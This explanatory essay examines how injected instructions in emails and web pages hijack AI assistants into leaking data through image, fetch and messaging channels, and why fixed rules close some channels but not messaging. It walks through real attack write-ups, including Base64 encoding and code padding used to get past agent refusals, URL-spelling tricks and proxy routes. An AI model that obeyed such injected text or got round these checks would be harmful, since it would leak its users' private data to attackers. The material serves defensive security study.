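# Why messaging tools are the hardest exfiltration channel to close for AI assistants

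## How does an AI assistant come to leak data, and what would it mean to close a channel?

An AI assistant is a large language model (a program that continues text by predicting what comes next) with access to someone's accounts and a set of tools. It can use the tools to search an inbox, open files, load web pages, post in a chat channel or send an email. To use a tool, the model writes a tool call, a structured request such as "send this text to this address", which ordinary software then carries out.

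Much of what an assistant reads comes from strangers. Anyone who knows an email address can send text to its inbox, and if the text contains instructions, the model may follow them. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection, in which instructions placed in content an assistant reads, such as an email, a web page or an invitation, make it act against its user's wishes. The attacker doesn't need access to the conversation between user and assistant, only a way to put text where the assistant will read it. The programmer Simon Willison says in his *My Lethal Trifecta talk at the Bay Area AI Security Meetup* (2025) that he coined the broader term "prompt injection" in September 2022 because developers were combining trusted instructions and untrusted text in one input. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) credits the indirect form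 to Greshake and colleagues and to Liu and colleagues.

Criminals have started to try prompt injection. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reported that the security company Barracuda had found phishing emails that target both human readers and AI assistants.

### One hijack from start to finish

Suppose a stranger emails someone whose assistant can both read and send mail. The email has no attachment or link, but it contains a passage addressed to the assistant, perhaps in white type on a white background. The assistant can read that passage even if the recipient never opens the email.

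A few hours later, the user asks for a summary of the day's mail. The software around the model collects the recent messages, including the stranger's, and combines them with the developer's standing instructions and the user's request. The model receives all of this as a single sequence of tokens, the word fragments it uses to process text.

The trouble starts at this step because language models lack a protection that databases have. Attackers used to type database commands into web forms, and badly written sites would run them. Programmers fixed this by sending the visitor's text to the database separately, labelled as data, so that the database could never execute it. But a language model has neither "data" nor "instruction" inside it, only a next token to predict, as David C points out in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National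 Cyber Security Centre. Developers can mark the emails as untrusted, which helps, but the marking is only more text in the same sequence, and nothing enforces it.

The model usually continues the text with a summary, but this time it may make a tool call that searches the mailbox for bank statements, then another that sends the results to an outside address. The receiving software checks that the request is well formed and that the account has permission to send mail, which is all it can check. The message goes out from a genuine account with valid credentials, and the model then writes the summary, which the user reads.

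A flaw in the mail application Superhuman, since fixed, allowed almost exactly this. As Willison described it in January 2026, a user asked for a summary of recent mail, and one untrusted email steered the assistant into submitting the contents of dozens of other messages, including financial, legal and medical ones, to an attacker's online form. The data left through an image address rather than an outgoing email, but every earlier step was the same.

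Attacks of this kind continue to appear. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) describes three that Cato Networks found against Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Microsoft's office software. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026), the email sits unopened until Copilot retrieves it while handling a legitimate request, and data then goes to the attacker's server through an image address, a saved file link or code. Microsoft patched the three paths between September 17 and November 15, 2026, and Cato knows of no real attacks that used them.

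### The confused deputy

An assistant in this position is what security engineers have long called a confused deputy, a program tricked into misusing authority it holds for someone else. The stranger in the example has no right to read the inbox, but the user gave the assistant that right, and the stranger benefits from it without breaking into anything.

*Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes the fault as a mismatch of authority. Whoever writes a web page is entitled to decide what it says, but not to redefine the task of a person whose assistant reads it. *Silent Egress* (2026) points out a difference from the classical confused deputy problem, in which it is unclear which party the deputy is serving. With an assistant, it is clear whom it serves but unclear what that person intended, because the request to read something and the instructions inside it both reach the model as language.

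How much this difference matters is debatable. David C thinks it matters a great deal, because programmers can repair a classical confused deputy but can only limit the damage from a language model, which he calls "inherently confusable." He advises designers to assume that an injection could do as much harm as an attacker with direct access to the model's tools.

### Three conditions for theft

An assistant can be thoroughly confusable and still have nothing to steal, or no way to get it out. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, set out three conditions that together make theft possible:

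- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any route by which an attacker's text or images can reach the model
- the ability to communicate externally in a way that could carry the data to the attacker

His usual example is an imaginary email assistant called Marvin. An attacker writes to Marvin's owner, greets Marvin by name, and asks it to forward any email about a password reset to an outside address, then delete the forwarded copies and the request. Whoever holds a reset link can often take over the account it belongs to. An assistant that can read and send email meets all three conditions without any other tools.

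The conditions can also occur together in less obvious places. Willison's other example is a connector that let assistants work with GitHub, a site where programmers store code. Researchers at Invariant Labs posted a public comment that did not look like an attack. It asked for more recognition for the project's author, including a list of everything else the author was working on. The assistant read the comment, looked through the author's private projects, and put descriptions of them into a public proposal for changes.

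Theft requires all three conditions, so removing any one of them prevents it. But an assistant that cannot send anything out can still cause other harm, such as deleting files or misleading its user, if it follows instructions in a stranger's text.

### The exits

An exfiltration channel is any action by the assistant whose effects can reveal data to an attacker. Most reported cases use one of three types of channel.

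A rendering channel leaks data when software displays something. To show an image, a chat window contacts the server named in the image's web address, which can also contain extra text. A hijacked assistant (one following injected instructions with its user's access rights) can write a reference to an image on the attacker's server and put private data into the address. When the window loads the image, the attacker finds the data in the server's log. The user doesn't have to click anything and may see only a small broken picture. Willison calls this one of the most common early forms of the attack and says researchers have reported it dozens of times.

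A fetch channel works the same way, except that the assistant itself requests the address, using a tool for reading web pages. The request delivers the data, so the attack succeeds even if no useful page comes back.

Messaging tools send content to other people by email, chat post, calendar invitation or shared event. The attacker doesn't need to fit the data into a URL, as they would when leaking it through an image or page load. The message body can carry the data in full and in plain language to a recipient the attacker controls. Sending data out is the purpose of a messaging tool, whereas it is only a side effect of loading an image or page.

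These families overlap. In May 2026 Willison wrote about a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, which could email its own user without approval. Those emails could contain external images, so opening one could trigger a rendering leak. The list is also incomplete. The GitHub proposal was a kind of publishing, and an assistant that can run code has other ways to send data out.

### Closing a channel and narrowing it

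Closing a channel means setting a fixed rule that stops private data from leaving through it, whatever the model does. Narrowing a channel reduces how much data leaves or how often. David C's worst case, in which the attacker writes every tool call, gives a practical test. If private data still can't get out through the channel, it is closed.

A fixed rule, such as "Never load images from servers that are not on this list", runs in ordinary software outside the model, so no wording in an email can override it. Training only makes a model likely to ignore injected instructions, and how likely depends on the wording, the setting and some chance. Training can therefore narrow a channel but can't close it. The same is true of using a second model to scan for attacks, and of asking the user to confirm each message, which depends on how carefully the user reads.

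The difference matters because attackers can try again. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. A defence that stops 99% of attempts has about a 63% chance of letting at least one through in a hundred tries. Real attempts aren't independent, since an attack that failed once tends to fail again, but a persistent attacker varies the wording. This is why Willison calls 99% a failing grade in application security.

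Some fixed rules narrow a channel without closing it. Suppose a rule lets an assistant choose freely among 26 web addresses, all on a server the attacker can watch. Each request can then convey up to log₂ 26, or about 4.7 bits, which is one letter of the alphabet. Over many requests, an attacker can collect a name or a password. Rules can also have gaps. According to AIAIAI.FYI, one lesson of the Copilot attacks is that a documented block on outbound traffic failed.

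### Why attention moved to the exits

Of Willison's three conditions, people want an assistant because it can use their private data, and an inbox consists of untrusted content, so the condition left to remove is the third, a way to send data out. Willison observed in June 2025 that vendors had promptly fixed almost all of the leaks he had collected, usually by blocking that route. Injected text could still mislead the model afterwards, but the model could no longer send out the data it gathered.

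In August 2025, developers could not reliably make models ignore injected instructions, so it made sense to use a less direct defense such as closing channels. The security writer Bruce Schneier, quoted by Willison (2025), said that no AI agents were secure against these attacks. That December, OpenAI admitted that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

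Models have become much harder to hijack since then. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports 99.79% resistance to indirect injections in the company's automated tests, up from 96.23%, and according to The Decoder, no attack succeeded against Anthropic's Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. Attackers do better when they can try repeatedly. On a benchmark from the testing company Gray Swan, the estimated success rate with 15 attempts per scenario was 8.5% against GPT-6 Astra and 2.0% against Opus 5.

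In the public test closest to the Marvin example, the defence also held. Irarrázaval (2026), in *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant*, invited strangers to email an assistant running Anthropic's older Opus 4.6 and make it reveal a file of secrets. It received more than 6,000 emails and never leaked the secrets. This is some evidence for the defence, but the conditions favoured the assistant. It had instructions not to reply to emails, and after about 500 of them it had noted that the volume suggested a coordinated security exercise. An attacker who sends one careful email to an unsuspecting user's assistant would not raise that suspicion.

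There is also reason to doubt that such training will ever amount to a guarantee. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, found that when models identify the source of a passage, its style can count for more than the labels around it. In one experiment, an agent read web pages containing an order to find secret files and upload them. The user had explicitly warned it about malicious injections, and in the run they describe, the agent noted that uploading secrets was not allowed. A forged paragraph in the style of the model's own reasoning was enough to override that judgment.

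A test can only cover the attacks its designers thought of. In August 2026 Anthropic published an outside evaluation in which none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against its coding agent, Claude Code, running with an automatic safety check. Later that month the researcher Johann Rehberger described an attack on the same setup that he said worked 80% of the time. Willison, who reported both results, accepted a reader's objection that this was not strictly prompt injection, because the agent never obeyed hidden instructions and instead ran code without detecting that it would load a malicious file. The objection to the label is fair, but the attacker still gained access.

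In late 2026, injection fails far more often against the best models than it did in 2025, but nobody has shown a method that makes it fail every time. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which the company began offering to ordinary ChatGPT users in June 2026, reflects this limit. It restricts outbound network requests by fixed rules. According to its help page, the mode does not keep injected instructions out of the content ChatGPT processes, and is meant to block the last stage of the theft, when the data would leave.

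## How have the image and web-fetch channels been narrowed, and what still leaks?

Vendors have narrowed the image and web-fetch channels by restricting which web addresses an assistant may load, because both channels carry stolen data in the address.

### ShadowLeak

In 2025, the security company Radware found a fetch leak in Deep Research, a ChatGPT mode that reads sources and writes a report, and that users can connect to their Gmail accounts. Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes an email that looked like a routine note about a company restructuring but contained instructions that an attacker could hide in tiny or white type. The instructions told the agent to find an employee's full name and home address elsewhere in the inbox, then put them in a URL and open it. The URL was presented as a staff directory but led to the attacker's server.

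The attack took effect only when the user asked Deep Research for a report on the day's email. The agent then read the genuine personnel email along with the attacker's and requested the page.

The researchers needed several attempts. The agent refused a plain request to send personal data to an outside address, and refused again when the email presented the transfer as something the user wanted. Naming the browsing tool and asking for retries got some requests through, though sometimes without the data. The researchers finally succeeded by telling the agent to encode the details first, supposedly for security. They used Base64, which rewrites data as ordinary characters. Anyone can reverse it, but the software that handled the request received only a harmless-looking string. Radware reports a 100% success rate for this version in repeated tests, but doesn't say how many tests it ran.

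The request came from OpenAI's servers, not the user's computer, so a company that filtered its employees' web traffic would not have seen it. Radware also noticed that OpenAI already restricted the addresses from which ChatGPT could load images, but found no comparable restriction on the pages the agent could open.

Radware reported the flaw on June 18, 2025, and OpenAI had fixed it by early August. A Radware spokesperson said the company had not seen anyone exploit it, according to The Record's *OpenAI fixes zero-click ShadowLeak vulnerability affecting ChatGPT Deep Research agent*.

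### From blocked images to public addresses

The earliest fixes dealt with images. Johann Rehberger reported the image leak to OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023, as he recounts in *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* on his security blog, Embrace The Red. That May, Microsoft fixed the leak in Bing Chat, its assistant at the time, with a content security policy, which is a list a website sends to the browser of the servers its pages may load content from. The browser won't load an image from a server that isn't on the list.

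OpenAI moved more slowly. In December 2023 it added a check on addresses, but didn't explain how the check decided that an address was safe. Rehberger found ways around it and presented some of them at a security conference in 2024. He also found that OpenAI's Mac and iPhone apps lacked the check. OpenAI tightened the check around August 2025.

OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) gives two reasons why a list of trusted websites isn't enough. Many reputable sites forward visitors to other addresses, so a request that starts at a trusted site can end at the attacker's. People also visit far more sites than any short list covers, and if the software keeps warning them, they learn to click through without thinking.

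Limiting how the model may alter an address also proved too weak. After OpenAI fixed ShadowLeak, Radware followed up with an attack called ZombieAgent. *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack* describes how the injected instructions supplied ready-made addresses that differed only in the last character, one for each letter and digit. The agent could spell out the stolen data by opening them in the right order. OpenAI then barred ChatGPT from opening links from emails unless they met certain conditions, such as appearing in a well-known public index.

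The rule that OpenAI described in January 2026 uses the same idea and covers both pages and images. A crawler, which explores the web as a search engine does, records public addresses without access to users' conversations, accounts or personal data. The assistant can load an address automatically if that exact address is in the crawler's records. Otherwise, software either tells the assistant to try another site or warns the user that the link may contain information from the conversation. As Rehberger understands it, an address the user types into the chat also counts as safe for that session.

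Anthropic arrived at a similar rule without using a crawler in this way. Willison (2026) explains in *How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets* that Anthropic meant Claude's page-fetching tool to open only exact addresses that the user had entered or that Claude's search tool had returned. If an attacker tells Claude to add the user's recent answers to the end of an address and visit the result, the tool blocks the request because neither the user nor the search tool supplied that address.

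### An address that owes nothing to the user's data

Both rules are meant to keep the address from depending on the user's private data. OpenAI's rule requires the address to have been public already, independently of anyone's conversation, which makes it much less likely to contain something private from that conversation. Anthropic's rule only lets the model copy an existing address, so the model cannot write anything into it.

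The rule works as intended if whoever or whatever builds the set of permitted addresses does so without seeing the private data. Software can then check whether an address is in the set without understanding the conversation or guessing whether an attacker has taken over the model. Anthropic's version is a little looser than OpenAI's because Claude writes its own search queries, so private data could in principle affect which addresses the search returns.

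Users lose little under such a rule because most of the pages they ask an assistant to read have the same address for everyone. A page about a drug's side effects, for example, has the same address whatever the reader's name or medical history. The assistant can use that private information to decide what to read and how to explain it, without sending it to the website.

Some addresses that users need are not in the index. A page may be too new for the crawler to have found, a colleague may have shared a private link, and some sites put a visitor's search terms into the address. The user then has to paste in the link or deal with a warning. OpenAI's post gives no figures on how often the warnings appear, so the claim that the rule causes users little trouble is based on how people generally use the web, not on a measurement. The warning also leaves the decision to the user, so OpenAI has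 narrowed the channel for addresses outside the index but has not closed it.

### Spelling with permitted pages

The rule limits what an address can contain, but a hijacked assistant can still use private data to choose which permitted address to open.

Claude's fetching tool could also follow links on pages it had already fetched. Ayush Paul exploited this in an attack that Willison reported in July 2026. Paul built a site with instructions for visiting AI assistants to authenticate themselves by giving their user's name. He wrote that the fetching tool's limits meant they had to find the user's profile by going through a directory letter by letter. Each page had new links, and the sequence Claude followed spelled out the user's name.

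Paul obtained the user's name, home city and employer even though Claude only followed links supplied by his site and never had to compose an address. The information came from Claude's memories of the user's earlier chats. Paul's site showed the instructions only to visitors that identified themselves as Claude's fetching tool, so a person who opened the page to check it would not have seen them. Anthropic said it had already identified the problem internally, and it paid no bounty. It has since stopped the tool from following links in fetched pages.

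This fix stopped attackers from using pages that a server generates on demand, which were their easiest supply of addresses. OpenAI's rule does the same, since the crawler must have seen each address beforehand. But attackers can prepare a set of indexed pages in advance. Rehberger described a way to do this in 2023, and says that OpenAI acknowledges it in its technical paper on the new rule, *Preventing URL-Based Data Exfiltration in Language-Model Agents*. The attacker assigns one page to each letter and digit, and the injected instructions tell the model which page stands for which character. This takes 36 pages, and anyone with a fairly large blog probably has that many in the index already.

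If an assistant can choose among 36 pages, each fetch carries at most log₂ 36, or about 5.2 bits, which is one character. A 10,000-character letter would take about 10,000 fetches, even without spaces or punctuation. A hijacked assistant with an email tool could send the same letter in one message.

The number of fetches falls slowly as the attacker adds pages. Embrace The Red mentions a possible vocabulary of thousands of pages. With 1,296 pages, one for every pair of characters, the letter still takes 5,000 fetches. With 46,656, one for every group of three, it takes about 3,300. An attacker who gave each common English word its own page might need fewer than 2,000. Sending the whole letter in a single fetch would require a page for every possible text of that length, which is 36^10,000 pages.

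For short secrets, however, the remaining leak is serious. A six-digit security code has a million possible values (just under 20 bits). Four fetches can convey it, because each one conveys one of 36 values and 36⁴ is about 1.7 million.

Rehberger suggests caching each page for a few minutes or stopping the agent from opening the same address twice in a session, so that the attacker learns nothing from repeat visits. This would help a good deal, but the order of the visits can still leak data. If the agent visits each of 36 pages once, there are 36! possible orders, enough to encode about 138 bits, or 27 characters. Rehberger points out that requests can also arrive out of order. If the order is lost, the attacker learns only which pages the agent opened, which is at most 36 bits, or about seven characters.

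An attacker could get around this limit by preparing a separate set of 36 pages for each position in the text. A 20-character name would need 720 pages, all indexed before the attack began. The attacker could then reuse those pages against other people. Rehberger had not recently tested whether ChatGPT limits repeat visits.

Under David C's test, which assumes the attacker writes every tool call, the fetch channel is still open. But it is now so slow that stealing a long document would take thousands of requests, which a monitoring system could notice.

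### Permitted servers that pass data on

Much larger leaks are possible when a rule approves a whole server instead of an exact address. Rehberger showed this in October 2025, after Anthropic gave Claude's code-running tool network access. As Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* explains, the tool could contact only a short list of domains by default. Most were there so that Claude could download software packages, but the list also included the server that developers' programs use to connect to Claude.

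That server stores files for its customers, and an attacker can be a customer. In Rehberger's demonstration, the user asked Claude to summarise a document that contained hidden instructions. Claude saved the user's last conversation to a file, then ran code that used the attacker's account key to upload the file to the attacker's account.

Claude often refused to do this, particularly when an account key appeared in plain text. Rehberger got past the refusals by surrounding the suspicious code with a lot of harmless code. According to the documentation he cites, a single upload can be up to 30 megabytes, about 3,000 times the size of the 10,000-character letter, and an attacker can upload more than one file.

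The network restriction worked as designed, since Claude contacted only a permitted server, but that server held both the user's files and the attacker's. Rehberger proposed letting the tool communicate only with the logged-in user's account. Anthropic closed his report within an hour, saying that it concerned model safety and was outside the scope of its reporting programme. Five days later the company confirmed that such leaks were in scope and that it should not have closed the report.

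Microsoft's Copilot has leaked data through permitted servers several times. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes a case in which one crafted email was enough to steal data. The attack got past Microsoft's injection detector and link filter, then used an image that loaded automatically. Copilot's content security policy should have stopped the image request from reaching the attacker. But the policy permitted a Microsoft Teams proxy, a server that fetches content on behalf of others, and the attacker sent the request through it.

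A year later, the search engine Bing provided a similar route. *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) describes an attack that the security company Varonis found in the business version of Copilot's search. The instructions were in a link to a genuine Microsoft address, which the victim had to click, whereas in the other cases here they were in an email or a page that the assistant read. Copilot treated the text in the link's search field as a request, searched the victim's mailbox, and wrote an image reference that contained the title of an email, which can include a security code.

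Microsoft had a safeguard that turned image references into harmless text, but it ran only after Copilot had finished its answer. The browser displayed the answer as it arrived, so it had already requested the image by then. The browser's content security policy allowed that request because it went to Bing. Bing's search for similar pictures works by having Bing's server fetch a picture from whatever address it receives, and this address belonged to the attacker and contained the stolen title. The browser's policy didn't apply to that fetch because Bing's server made it.

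Microsoft patched the flaw and rated it critical. But The Next Web reports that it scored only 6.5 out of 10 on the standard severity scale, because the attack required a click. Taler advises companies to review their lists of permitted domains, since any domain that fetches user-supplied addresses can carry data out.

One of the three ReLeak attacks that Cato Networks disclosed in December 2026 also sent data out through Bing. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Copilot put confidential information into an image address, the browser loaded the image, and Bing fetched it from the attacker's server. The user did not have to click anything. Cato reported its three findings to Microsoft between July 29 and August 20, after Varonis had published SearchLeak, and Microsoft patched the Bing route on November 15. The SearchLeak fix had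 evidently not blocked every way of sending data out through Bing.

An exact-address rule like OpenAI's should have stopped both Bing leaks. In each, the address the browser requested contained the victim's private data, so a crawler with no access to that data is very unlikely to have already recorded the address. Microsoft's policy checked only whether the request was going to Bing.

### Exits that nobody was checking

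The other two ReLeak attacks did not depend on Copilot displaying an image. In one, Copilot saved a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF file containing a link with confidential data in its address. The data leaked when Microsoft's background software later processed the file. The security company PromptArmor has pointed out that link previews in chat apps can cause a similar leak, because the app loads the address without waiting for a click.

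The remaining attack used Copilot's code interpreter, which runs programs in a closed environment, or sandbox, that is supposed to have no network access. The researchers bypassed this restriction and sent data straight to an outside server. Microsoft rated the flaw critical, with a severity score of 8.6, and patched it about two months before the others.

These thefts used abilities that Microsoft had added to Copilot for other purposes, and none required Copilot to send a message. Each ability gave data another way out and needed its own check. Rehberger worries about the same problem at OpenAI, where some developers may not know about the address check and may build features without it. ShadowLeak shows that this worry is reasonable. It succeeded because OpenAI checked image addresses but not the pages that its agent opened.

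Faisal quotes the Cato researchers as saying that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak, which members of the same team disclosed in June 2025. This seems fair for Copilot, because Microsoft's injection defences blocked none of the three attacks and one of the attacks repeated a known trick with Bing. It fits the address rules at OpenAI and Anthropic less well, because the remaining attacks against those rules extract characters one at a time.

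Customers also had nothing to install to fix the ReLeak flaws, because Microsoft made the changes on its own servers. Users had no reason to want the blocked behaviour, since nobody needs an assistant to hide confidential text in an image URL.

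## Why does the same repair fail for email, chat and invitations?

An assistant can read most web pages without putting anything private into the address, which is why the address rules cost users little. Messages are different, because people usually send one in order to tell somebody something. The case that no similar rule will work for messaging tools rests on four premises:

1. A messaging tool exists to carry content that depends on private data to someone else.
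2. A rule that content must not depend on private data therefore forbids the tool's ordinary use.
3. What separates theft from service is whether the user would want this person to have this information, and the form of the tool call does not show that.
4. The model is the component best placed to judge what the user would want, and it is also the component that an attacker may have hijacked.

If these hold, a rule that restricts message content will block ordinary messages, a rule that checks the form of the tool call will let stolen data through, and leaving the decision to the model means trusting something the attacker may control.

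### The same figures, sent to Dana and to Eve

Suppose a user who runs a small company asks an assistant to send the quarterly figures to Dana, the company's accountant. Dana works at an outside firm and gets these figures by email every quarter. The assistant finds her address in earlier mail, copies the revenue, payroll and tax totals from a spreadsheet, and sends them.

By the next quarter, an attacker, Eve, has emailed the user, posing as Dana. She claims to have changed firms and asks that future figures go to her new address. When the user makes the usual request, the assistant reads Eve's email while looking for Dana's address and sends the figures to Eve.

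| What the mail software can check | Email to Dana | Email to Eve |
|---|---|---|
| Is the request well formed? | Yes | Yes |
| May this account send mail? | Yes | Yes |
| Does the body contain the company's figures? | Yes | Yes |
| Is the recipient outside the company? | Yes | Yes |
| Has the company written to this address before? | Yes | No |
| Who reads mail at this address? | Unknown | Unknown |
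| Does the user want that person to have the figures? | Unknown | Unknown |

A rule against unfamiliar addresses would have stopped the email to Eve, but accountants do change firms. If Dana had really moved, her notice would also have come from an unfamiliar address, made the same request and led to the same kind of tool call. Software that checks only the items in the table has to treat the two notices alike, so it either refuses both and keeps the figures from Dana, or allows both and sends them to Eve. Telling the notices apart takes information from outside the table, which the company could get, for example, by calling the number it already had for Dana.

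*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) uses similar test cases. In one, a user has asked the assistant to handle scheduling emails for a workshop and send confirmations. In the harmless version, a partner's email invites the assistant to confirm. The attack version is almost identical but falsely claims that the assistant already has approval to act. To behave correctly, the assistant has to work out whether permission came from the user or only from the email.

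### Confinement and noninterference

The difficulty predates language models. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how a customer could run someone else's program on confidential data and be sure that it would not pass the data to the program's owner. Forbidding the program to call any other program would be enough, but Lampson called this rule "quite impractical."

He sorted the possible leaks into three kinds. A program can write to storage that its owner reads later. It can use a covert channel, one that nobody intended to carry information, such as the load it puts on the computer. Or it can misuse a legitimate channel. His example was the bill, because the program's owner has to receive a copy and the program can encode data in the amount.

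Restricting the form of bills would reduce that leak to a few bits or tens of bits. To remove it altogether, Lampson proposed a rule he called masking, under which the customer determines everything in the bill and the service can only accept or refuse the job. Companies already bought goods this way, using purchase orders.

Email is a legitimate channel too, but a restricted form does not help when Dana needs the actual figures. Masking would help, but the user would then have to write the email. Microsoft (2025) describes fixed rules that block leaks from Copilot through images and certain untrusted links, but for email in Outlook it relies on consent. Copilot can draft a message, but the user has to approve the text and send it. The company says it uses consent where it can't sufficiently detect or prevent the harm in other ways. Approval is weaker than masking because the user only checks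 what the model has written, and a draft addressed to Eve would have Dana's name at the top and the correct figures below.

*Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) defines exactly when one group of users has no effect on what another can see, a property it calls noninterference. The first group does not interfere with the second if deleting all of the first group's commands from any sequence, then running the rest, leaves the second group's output unchanged. The version for data is just as strict. If *s*(*x*) is what an outsider sees when the secret has the value *x*, then *s*(*m*) must equal *s*(*n*) for every pair of values *m* and *n*.

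The address rules at OpenAI and Anthropic nearly meet this condition for the text of an address, but not for the choice among permitted addresses. The condition makes no sense for Dana's email, because she would have to receive the same message whether revenue was $380,000 or $410,000. A reply to "Are you free on Thursday at three?" also fails the condition, because the answer depends on a private calendar. An invitation that proposes a free hour fails it too, as does a chat post about how a project is going.

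The same repair would nearly work for a few messages, because an assistant could choose from prewritten replies such as "Thank you, we have received your invoice." With 16 replies to choose from, each message conveys at most log₂ 16, or 4 bits, slightly less than one fetch from a set of 36 pages. Metere (2026) points out in *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* that an agent can always convey one bit by sending or not sending, so even a single fixed reply can leak something. A tool like this might suit a helpdesk, but it could not send anyone the quarterly figures.

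### Deciding what to release

Useful systems often have to reveal some secret data. In *Declassification*, Sabelfeld and Sands give the example of a password check, which reveals a little about the password each time it rejects a guess. Noninterference would forbid such a check. Systems usually handle this through declassification, a deliberate decision to release restricted data to someone who could not see it before. The main difficulty is preventing an attacker from controlling that decision.

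Limiting what the system releases isn't enough. Sabelfeld and Sands describe a policy that lets the system release at most four digits of a credit card number with each purchase. An attacker who can choose the digits can get the whole number by asking for different ones each time.

They also discuss robust declassification, which concerns who controls the release. It requires that an attacker who interferes with the system learn no more than one who only watches. The email to Eve fails this test because she got the figures by sending an email that changed where they went. If she had only watched her own mailbox, she would have received nothing.

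If nothing the assistant read could affect what it sent or to whom, it couldn't do many legitimate tasks. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) observes that an agent often can't fill in the details of a legitimate action until it has read something. Dana's address, for example, came from an old email. If she writes to ask for the tax total broken down by month, the user presumably wants the assistant to consider her request when it replies. Software can label text with its source, which helps to show whose words shaped a message, but somebody still has to decide which sources are allowed to shape it.

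### Who receives the figures, and on what terms

Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, gives a fuller account of what such a decision depends on. Her theory, contextual integrity, treats privacy as the appropriate flow of personal information, so sharing does not in itself reduce privacy. Whether a flow is appropriate depends on the norms of the setting. A complete norm specifies the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information and the terms on which it is shared, such as consent, confidentiality or a legal duty.

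The theory is about personal information, but it fits company accounts well enough. The emails to Dana and Eve have the same sender, subject and type of information, but differ in the recipient and the terms of sharing. Dana receives the figures in confidence as the company's accountant, while Eve has no such role and hasn't promised to keep them confidential. For Nissenbaum, a recipient is a person acting in a role, such as a physician or a priest. A tool call identifies the recipient only by an address, which doesn't establish the owner's role.

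Nissenbaum notes that the designers of a hospital's access system have fewer combinations to consider, because the setting limits who is involved and what kinds of information the system handles. A general assistant has no such limits, and its user may write to both a landlord and a sister under unwritten norms.

Even when the recipient is right, an agent with permission to read a record may pass on more than the task requires, according to *MNC* (2026), and deleting words such as "medical" may not help if the remaining pattern gives away the reason. For example, a calendar that shows someone as busy every Tuesday morning for six weeks could still suggest medical treatment.

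*The Claws in Plain Sight* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes access from authorization. Ordinary permissions determine whether an agent may use a tool, but not which facts it may put into the call. The researchers ran 90 test sessions in which a policy restricted the use of facts about an invented user, with varying pressure from a memo claiming that those facts were necessary. Models from DeepSeek and Anthropic put prohibited facts into the call in 40 of the sessions. The researchers only captured the proposed calls, so no data was sent. A check on the form of a call would not have caught the prohibited facts.

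### A judge that reads the attacker's email

Users know best what they want, but asking them before every message gives up much of the convenience of an assistant. If nobody asks the user, the model has the best chance of judging correctly because, unlike the mail software, it can read the earlier correspondence with Dana, connect it with the request, and recognize that a sudden change of address is a common trick.

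The same repair fails here because the model also reads Eve's email. Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026) write in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* that when a model makes privacy decisions from text that an adversary controls, "the enforcement mechanism and the attack surface coincide." They tested a defence that told the model to check who was asking whenever someone requested information, then get consent from the person concerned. Against this defence, attacks from the earlier work that produced it extracted 1.9% to 3.0% of the sensitive items, while three new attacks extracted 43.8% to 75.6%.

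None of the three attacks used prompt injection. In one, the attacker shared a page and invited the agent to fill in its part. The agent didn't treat this as a request for information, so it never began the procedure. In another, the attacker asked the agent to clean up a list that mixed true and false records, and the agent revealed which were true by refusing to delete them.

Adding a second model to check incoming text has a similar problem. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares recognising a well-made injection to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. Eve lies about an address in her email, which has nothing else obviously wrong with it. The checker can accept the lie if it reads the email, but it can't determine why the address changed without reading it.

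### Does the comparison with web addresses hold?

Fetch channels still leak, as the 36 indexed pages described on Embrace The Red show. One could therefore argue that fetch and messaging channels differ only in speed, which matters little when the secret is short.

*A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026) argues that limiting how much information leaks need not limit the harm, because a single bit can reveal whether someone has a particular diagnosis. Reducing a channel's capacity protects such a fact only if too little remains to convey it. The argument concerns capable agents that share enough background knowledge to pick out the most damaging fact without arranging it beforehand. An attacker who uses prompt injection has an easier job, because the injected instructions can name the fact. Messaging is therefore much more dangerous than a narrowed fetch channel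 for mailboxes and documents, but the fetch channel may be nearly as dangerous for a security code or a yes-or-no fact.

A message has an explicit recipient and usually leaves a copy in the Sent folder, which should make it easier to police than an image request that passes through somebody else's server. *SPILLWAY* (2026) describes a check on the recipient field that doesn't depend on the model's judgment. Before the agent can write to an address that the user didn't supply, the address must be in an index that software builds from structured fields, such as the sender and participants of a message. An address that also appears in free text doesn't qualify.

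This rule would stop an attacker who writes from one address and asks for the data to be sent to another. But Eve writes from the address she wants the assistant to use, so it is in the sender field of a real email. If she doesn't repeat it in the text, the rule alone seems to allow it. Before the check, *SPILLWAY* also removes passages it identifies as injected, but that depends on recognising Eve's lie.

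Even a message to the right person can leak data to others, for example through the link previews that PromptArmor described. Metere adds that a harmless-looking message to a permitted destination can hide data in its spacing or word choice, which anyone who sees the message and knows the code can read. The copy in the Sent folder may help an investigator afterwards, but it doesn't get the figures back.

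However, if the user can list in advance everyone the assistant may write to, a fixed rule can stop it from addressing a message to anyone else, whatever the model does. The argument that messaging is the hardest channel to close is therefore strongest for assistants that write to new people because of something they have read.

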